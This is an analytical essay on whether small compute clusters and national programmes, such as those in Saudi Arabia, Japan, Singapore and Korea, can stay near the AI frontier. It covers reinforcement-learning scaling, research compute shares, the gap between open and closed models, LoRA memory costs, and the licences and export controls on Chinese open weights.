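Toby Ord of the University of Oxford thinks that the frontier's increases in reinforcement learning will soon become impractical. His paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of using more computation, training a model for longer and letting it reason for longer when it answers. Developers typically need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation at answering time. Ord argues that the large gains so far were possible because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. Most future gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which adds a cost every time the model is used.

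Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) derives the figure from OpenAI's launch chart for o1. On AIME, a hundredfold increase in answering computation raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66. The second slope is roughly half the first, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in answering computation would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. With the unrounded scores the result is nearer 4,000, so the estimate is sensitive to small differences in reading the chart.

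Epoch AI accepts that extra reasoning at answering time is often more efficient for tasks a model can already do. But it doubts the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. It also argues that reinforcement learning has become more efficient since o1. The recipe Khatri and colleagues tested had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though their experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's. Under Ord's arithmetic, doubling the slope would reduce 10,000 to 100.

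Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance is also falling, by five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

If Ord is right, the leaders' advantage in training chips will matter less, but everyone, including a small operator, will face higher running costs. If Epoch AI is right, the small operator and its larger rivals will all get more from each chip. Neither outcome clearly favours the small cluster. Epoch AI's reply suggests that an operator should copy new training methods quickly, since a better algorithm can help as much as having many times the hardware.

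### The cost of finding out what works

Developers compete on more than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending. It estimated the cost of the companies' released models from each model's size and training data. The last column converts the total into the number of chips it would rent for a full year at $2 an hour each.

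| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Equivalent in rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 285,000 |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 8,000 |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 12,000 |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The percentages are shares of spending. Because experiments often leave chips idle, research accounts for a smaller share of the computation than of the money.

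A follower should be able to skip many of these experiments by reading what the leaders publish, training on their models' outputs, or just knowing that an approach works before testing it. Followers would then use a larger share of their computing for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding MiniMax's video models from the final runs also lowers its share to about 12 per cent, although that understates the true figure because the total still includes research on those models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

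Even these two followers spent as much on research computing as renting eight to twelve thousand chips would cost. An operator with a thousand chips could do a final run like those described in earlier sections, but far fewer experiments than Z.ai. It would depend on published recipes, which seldom carry over perfectly, as Thomson Reuters found when it moved from its smaller model to its larger one.

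### Faster progress in pretraining

In 2025, OpenAI's progress came mainly from post-training, and a follower with a good base model could concentrate on the same stage. By late 2026, OpenAI's pretraining was improving quickly again. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the company's record of pretraining loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it was falling by about 2 per cent a year before the change and by about 14 per cent a year after it.

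The new rate is based on less than a year of data and may not last. LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The jump may therefore combine two years of delayed gains from ordinary research with later, larger runs on chips that OpenAI already had. This explanation is consistent with SemiAnalysis' account of OpenAI's earlier pretraining problems. If it is correct, much of the acceleration was a one-time recovery, though the resulting models are just as capable.

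Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a safety limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, including everything they learn in reinforcement learning. It would also be easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If laboratories adopted such a limit, the largest companies would put more money into the stage in which developers with small clusters hope to compete.

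The fall in loss matters to a small operator because the same reinforcement learning achieves more on a better base model. OpenAI now has such models but doesn't publish them, so a small operator can benefit only if the developers of open-weight models make similar progress. Outsiders can't use OpenAI's figures to check whether they have, because the test text is private.

### The gap between open and closed models

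In direct comparisons of released models, the best open-weight models have kept pace with closed models so far. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that they were about four months behind on Epoch AI's general index and 4.4 months behind on METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a trend fitted to a few releases is weak evidence for that.

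A newer measurement puts the gap at about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a single index and finds the first public closed model that had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

| Open-weight model | Days behind the closed frontier at release |
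|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These figures don't show the gap widening after OpenAI's pretraining sped up in February 2026, but they cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and METR's chart of OpenAI's losses includes an internal model. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model in any laboratory is therefore probably longer than three months.

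The gap also depends on the field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model. In Mozilla's September comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 per cent of the time. But Kimi K3 was only half a point behind OpenAI's Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and it came first on BrowseComp, a test of web research.

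A developer who adapts an open model adds its own development time to this delay. A team that started with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release and took three months, as Thomson Reuters did, would finish with a base about five months behind the closed models, if no laboratory released a better open model in the meantime. Its own training would have to make up those five months to match the closed models. Thomson Reuters may have achieved that in law, but not in general ability. A small cluster can therefore keep pace in general ability only to the extent that the suppliers of open models do.

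### Fitting a larger base into a small cluster

The best open-weight base models are also becoming harder to train further because they are getting larger. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A mixture-of-experts design limits the computation per token, but the chips must still hold every parameter in memory.

Ordinary full training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

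- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which the update should move it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that small updates do not disappear in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the usual training algorithm keeps

For Kimi K3, that comes to

2.8 × 10¹² × 16 bytes ≈ 45 terabytes

which would fill some 235 chips with 192 gigabytes each, before the model has written a single rollout.

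Generating rollouts takes many more chips than updating the model. Prime Intellect used almost three rollout chips for every training chip on INTELLECT-3, and Khatri and colleagues used four. At those ratios, 235 training chips would need roughly 650 to 940 rollout chips, for a total of about 900 to 1,200. The right ratio depends on the model and the tasks, but a full reinforcement learning run on Kimi K3 could easily occupy an entire thousand-chip cluster, leaving no chips for experiments.

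Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Drayson used for Jupiter-N, removes most of the memory problem. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, P and Q, whose product is added to it:

W_new = W + PQ

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. With a rank of 16, P is 8,000 by 16 and Q is 16 by 8,000, so together they contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as W. Only the numbers in P and Q need gradients, precise copies and running averages. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or less if the developer stores them in a more compact format.

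| Base | Parameters | Full training: memory and 192 GB chips | Frozen weights under LoRA: memory and 192 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 10.7 TB, 56 chips | 1.3 TB, 7 chips |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 17.6 TB, 92 chips | 2.2 TB, 12 chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB, 234 chips | 5.6 TB, 30 chips |

Both methods need further memory for intermediate results, and LoRA needs a little for the added matrices.

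Jupiter-N shows that LoRA works on a fairly large model. Full training of its 120-billion-parameter base would need about 1.9 terabytes of memory, more than eight 192-gigabyte chips can hold, yet Drayson trained it on eight chips. That training was supervised fine-tuning, but there is reason to expect LoRA to suit reinforcement learning too. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, which a small set of added parameters can plausibly store. Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. The models it tested had about 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a base hundreds of times larger.

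LoRA saves much less computation than memory. It avoids calculating gradients for the frozen weights, which cuts the computation in each update by about a third. The whole model must still generate every rollout. An operator with a few hundred chips could therefore apply reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, though more slowly than a larger rival.

The method is less suitable for teaching a base model new material, as Thomson Reuters found when it tried to add legal knowledge this way. A country that wants to add its own law or language to a model of this size may still need full training, which would require the 235 chips.

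## National models on Chinese weights and the terms of supply

Several governments depend on Chinese suppliers of open models, as small companies do. Saudi Arabia, Japan and Singapore have each backed a national model built on Chinese weights. The main goal of all three projects was strength in local languages, so even complete success would be weak evidence that a country can come near the frontier this way.

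### Arabic, Japanese and Southeast Asian models

In early September 2026 Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released humain-m3 as a research preview. Dou reports in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* that Humain commissioned the model and the Chinese developer MiniMax delivered it. Humain-m3 is based on MiniMax's M3, a mixture-of-experts model with 428 billion parameters, and was given continued pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text.

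Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese round-up of national models, lists M3 as having 23 billion active parameters. By the rule of thumb for training computation, training it on a trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or 96,000 H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed. A thousand chips could finish in four days, or in under a month if the run were as slow as Thomson's. Because this is a modest amount of computation, Saudi Arabia probably hired MiniMax more for its expertise than for its chips.

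Humain reports an average of 89.37 per cent on seven Arabic tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader would need the unmodified M3's score on the same tests to judge how much the Arabic text helped. Middle East AI News (2026) reports that Humain plans safety alignment and fine-tuning before it publishes the weights, so the training described so far is not the reinforcement learning route. A foreign company did that training. Humain also continues to develop ALLaM, its own family of Arabic models.

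Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, published Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026, and a government programme paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) credits "the best from the open source community" without naming DeepSeek. Huxiu reports that developers found the label "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file within hours of its release. Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, the same figures as DeepSeek-V3. Rakuten had also removed DeepSeek's licence file, and it restored a notice of DeepSeek's copyright only after developers found the label.

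Rakuten fine-tuned DeepSeek's model on its own cluster with its own Japanese data, according to Rakuten (2025), which mentions no reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 8.88 on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored 8.67. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then and also served as the judge. The comparison includes six other models aimed at Japanese but not the DeepSeek base, so the gain from Rakuten's training is unknown.

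Singapore was more open about its base model. The state-funded programme AI Singapore had built its SEA-LION models on Meta's Llama, then switched to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for version 4, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba Cloud provided technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the tests. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) describes continued pretraining on about 100 billion tokens in seven regional languages, then post-training on about eight million question-and-answer pairs. By the same rule of thumb, the continued pretraining needed only about 13,000 H100-hours. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* reports that the model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of Southeast Asian language tests.

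Seven months later AI Singapore moved to a newer base, Qwen3.6-27B. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* states that the post-training consisted "solely of distillation and model merging", with no reinforcement learning and with Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher. SEA-LION is the best example so far of a national team repeating its adaptation as new bases appear. But Alibaba supplied both the student and the teacher, and the tests cover language, culture, chat and instruction-following, which are far from the tasks on which frontier models differ.

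### Korea's dependence on Qwen

The best count of how far developers rely on Chinese base models comes from South Korea. Choi Seong-jin of Hanyang University examined 1,845 language models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that 49.3 per cent of them were built on Chinese bases, 35.9 per cent on American ones and 14.9 per cent on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2 per cent in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2025.

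Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 864 models, or about 95 per cent of those on Chinese bases, so Alibaba's licensing decisions matter far more to Korean developers than those of all other Chinese laboratories combined. However, the count gives experiments the same weight as commercial products. An industry official quoted in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) links the growth to lightweight experiments and everyday development work.

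Companies may not know whether the AI they use is Chinese. None of the 102 small and medium-sized firms surveyed for the same study said they used Chinese AI services, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, an article in ZDNet Korea.

### What Seoul's originality rule protects

The Korean government is also funding models built without foreign weights. Its sovereign AI programme has provided about 200 billion won ($151 million) in support and requires technological independence. Earlier in 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet group, for using components of Qwen. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced to the next stage in August.

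Two of those three had faced similar complaints. Huxiu reports that SK Telecom's code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's, and that Upstage had copied some components from the Chinese developer Zhipu without removing all the copyright marks. The disputed parts of Naver's model were its vision and audio encoders, the trained networks that turn pictures and sound into a form the language model can process. Replacing an encoder means repeating the training, which takes much longer than rewriting code. That difference would explain why Naver was eliminated and the other two were not, although Huxiu does not give the programme's reasoning.

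Huxiu also counts India's Sarvam AI among the users of DeepSeek because Sarvam adopted DeepSeek's attention design and GRPO, though Sarvam says it trained its model from scratch. This definition of dependence is too broad, because DeepSeek can change the licence on its next weights but can't withdraw a method it has published.

The rule is meant to secure a supply of models that no foreign company can cut off. In July 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, warned that Chinese developers might close their models once openness had served its purpose. In October, after an opposition lawmaker pointed out that the government's AI platform for civil servants included a model from a Beijing institute, Bae promised to replace that model with one from the programme.

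According to 김, the Korean government's performance target is the level of Chinese open-weight models, which a Korean company can already download for free. Korea is therefore paying for independence and control, and to keep teams that know how to pretrain a large model. The UAE made a similar choice when it moved K2 Think to its own base model.

The programme will not quickly displace Qwen from ordinary development work. Its second-round models have 250 to 750 billion parameters, too many for most small firms to run on their own servers, whereas Qwen comes in many sizes. An official of Korea's AI and software industry association suggests adding smaller models to the programme, and naming the base model and its licence in every contract for an AI product.

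### What the licences allow

Chinese licences became less predictable during 2026, but they did not all become stricter.

| Weights | Released in 2026 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy3 Preview | April | Excludes Korea |
| Tencent Hy3 | July | None (Apache 2.0) |
| Kimi K3 | July | Some companies with over $20 million in annual revenue need an agreement |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | August | Some companies with over $50 million in annual revenue need an agreement |
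| Qwen3.8-27B | August | None (Apache 2.0) |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November | Excludes Korea, the EU and the UK |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 24 November | None (Apache 2.0) |

(Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification.)

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 with the one for Kimi K2 a year earlier. K2's only unusual condition was that very large products had to display the model's name. K3's licence keeps that condition and adds another for "Model as a Service" businesses, meaning those that let outsiders use a language model and control its inputs, settings or training data.

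The new clause covers more than reselling K3. Under the licence text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a company that runs any such business needs an agreement before using K3 or a derivative for "any commercial purpose" if its combined revenue with its affiliates exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Humain, for example, gives developers access to models through its Node platform. If it passed the revenue threshold, it would need Moonshot's consent even to use a fine-tuned K3 in its own commercial chatbot.

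The clause would often not apply to a government. The licence exempts internal use, so a ministry could adapt K3 for its own staff without asking permission. It also sets no regional limits. But a national laboratory that offered its adapted model to start-ups through an API would be running a Model as a Service business, and would have to track its revenue and that of its affiliates.

Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model requires a separate licence for qualifying services and for an "AI work assistant" if the company's total revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Thomson Reuters, which built Thomson on an earlier Qwen, sells AI tools to lawyers and has revenue far above that threshold. It would probably need Alibaba's permission to build the next generation of Thomson on the largest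 Qwen3.8.

Forkast describes this licence as a retreat from the permissive terms of earlier Qwen releases. But Qwen's model card describes the release as the first time Alibaba has published a model of its top "Max" class, so developers gained conditional access to a model that Alibaba would previously have kept private. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the model ranked fifth overall and second among open models on Artificial Analysis' index.

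Baidu's regional exclusion goes further than any revenue condition, and it applies to the kind of model that suits this method. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) presents the weights from the end of pretraining, before any other training, as a starting point for reinforcement learning and adaptation. The model has 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, and Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens. Repeating that training would take about two million H100-hours, or nearly twelve weeks on a thousand chips. Clause 5.3 of the licence bars anyone outside the permitted territory from using or modifying the model. As 김 reports, the bar also covers derivatives and the text they generate. A French laboratory could not avoid it by downloading a version fine-tuned elsewhere, or by distilling from its answers.

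Less than three weeks later Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, which lets developers run the model themselves, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). This version has no regional limit. Baidu has not explained why it excluded Korea from the first version. MiniMax, which excluded Korea, the EU, the UK and the US from an image model in November, cites differences in AI regulation, copyright and content rules. MiniMax can apply safeguards to a service it runs but not to weights that others modify.

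### Controls in Beijing and Washington

Governments could interrupt the supply even if the companies wanted to continue. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

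For a small operator, this protects existing downloads better than future ones, because officials could still delay or refuse a simplified licence for a particular model. The draft also covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, so a commissioned project like humain-m3 might face more scrutiny than an ordinary download. Releases continued in the weeks after the draft. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Baidu published both ERNIE models that month.

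China also has a diplomatic reason to keep publishing its models. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping opened Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026 with an appeal for international cooperation, and that Beijing pledged there to support open-source models and provide AI as an "international public good". If China closed its models, it would lose influence over the countries that now build on them. It is therefore less likely to stop publishing altogether, but it could still exclude particular countries or hold back its best model.

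Washington could restrict use of the models. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* mentions the risk of a new US ban in connection with Kimi K3. Supporters of a ban can cite the accusations of distillation and the leverage China gains over foreign industries. But American companies would be among the first to suffer, since Cursor and Prime Intellect both built models on Chinese weights.

A purely domestic ban would not bind a laboratory in Riyadh or Seoul, but it could still affect one if it sold products in the United States or if Hugging Face, an American company, had to remove the files. Even then, Alibaba's models would remain available on its own platform, ModelScope. Sanctions that reached foreign users would be more serious. The industry official quoted by Lee considers sudden sanctions or licence changes a greater danger to Korean companies than information leaks.

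### How long a frozen base stays useful

Supporters of adaptation reply that nobody can disable weights that a user has already downloaded. They are largely right. Kimi K3's weights occupy 1.56 terabytes, so a government could store copies of all the leading open models at trivial cost. A stricter licence on the next version would not change the terms of the stored one. Apache 2.0 expressly grants permanent, irrevocable rights. Moonshot's K3 licence has no end date and no clause for withdrawing permission, although it does not use the word "irrevocable". It requires users to obey applicable laws, so a government could still make using the model illegal in its own territory.

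A cut-off would therefore leave developers with the base models they already have but no newer ones. Their existing services would keep running, unlike those of the customers who lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. An old base model might be good enough for a Welsh assistant or a Thai legal model for years, especially with search tools to supply new facts.

An operator near the frontier would fall behind quickly if it could not replace its base model. If its base started four months behind the closed models and it got no replacement for a year, it would end the year about sixteen months behind in general ability. Even if its own training made up seven months, the most that Thomson Reuters claims, it would still be nine months behind. If Mozilla's estimate of the trend holds, the length of task that closed models can complete would grow about four and a half times during that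 year.

More reinforcement learning could slow the decline in a chosen field. Composer 2.5 improved greatly on Composer 2 from the same checkpoint, but it used much more computation than a modest cluster could supply. A base can also become outdated quickly, even without a cut-off. By early December 2026, three months after humain-m3, MiniMax had introduced M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. Repeating the Arabic pretraining on M4 would take almost three times as much computation as on M3.

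Stored weights are valuable mainly because they give a country time to find or build another base. A modest cluster could pretrain a large base in a few months, but only with a team that had done pretraining before. Korea's rule keeps such teams in practice, while a country that had only fine-tuned Qwen would first have to assemble a team.

### Bases from outside China

An operator that avoids Chinese weights can choose from several large models but gives up some ability. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo trailed the closed frontier at its release by nearly four months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did at its release. This extra lag is about as long as the entire lag Mozilla estimates for the best open models.

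Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Huxiu points out that its mixture-of-experts design comes from DeepSeek-V3. Like Sarvam, the lab drew on published research, and the supply of weights remains under American control.

Nvidia's Nemotron models are smaller but easier to adapt. Nemotron 3 Super, the base of Jupiter-N, has 120 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Kimi K3. Nvidia has disclosed its datasets, which helps developers preserve existing skills during later training. But the models can be less capable than Chinese ones of similar size. Nemotron-Cascade 2, at the small end of the range, trailed an Alibaba model in knowledge and practical work.

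American weights also come with restrictions. Huxiu notes that the licence for Meta's Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models from developers in the EU. The June order against Anthropic showed that the US government is willing to restrict foreign access to American AI. A country that uses an American base to protect itself from Chinese government decisions is therefore still exposed to US ones.

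Outside both countries, the UAE's K2 Horizon comes with its training data and code, though the early version of its 32-billion-parameter model performed much worse than a smaller Qwen model. Korea's three remaining teams are due to publish their next results in February 2027. If one of them matches the Chinese open models and allows others to modify its weights, small operators will have a strong base model from a third supplier.
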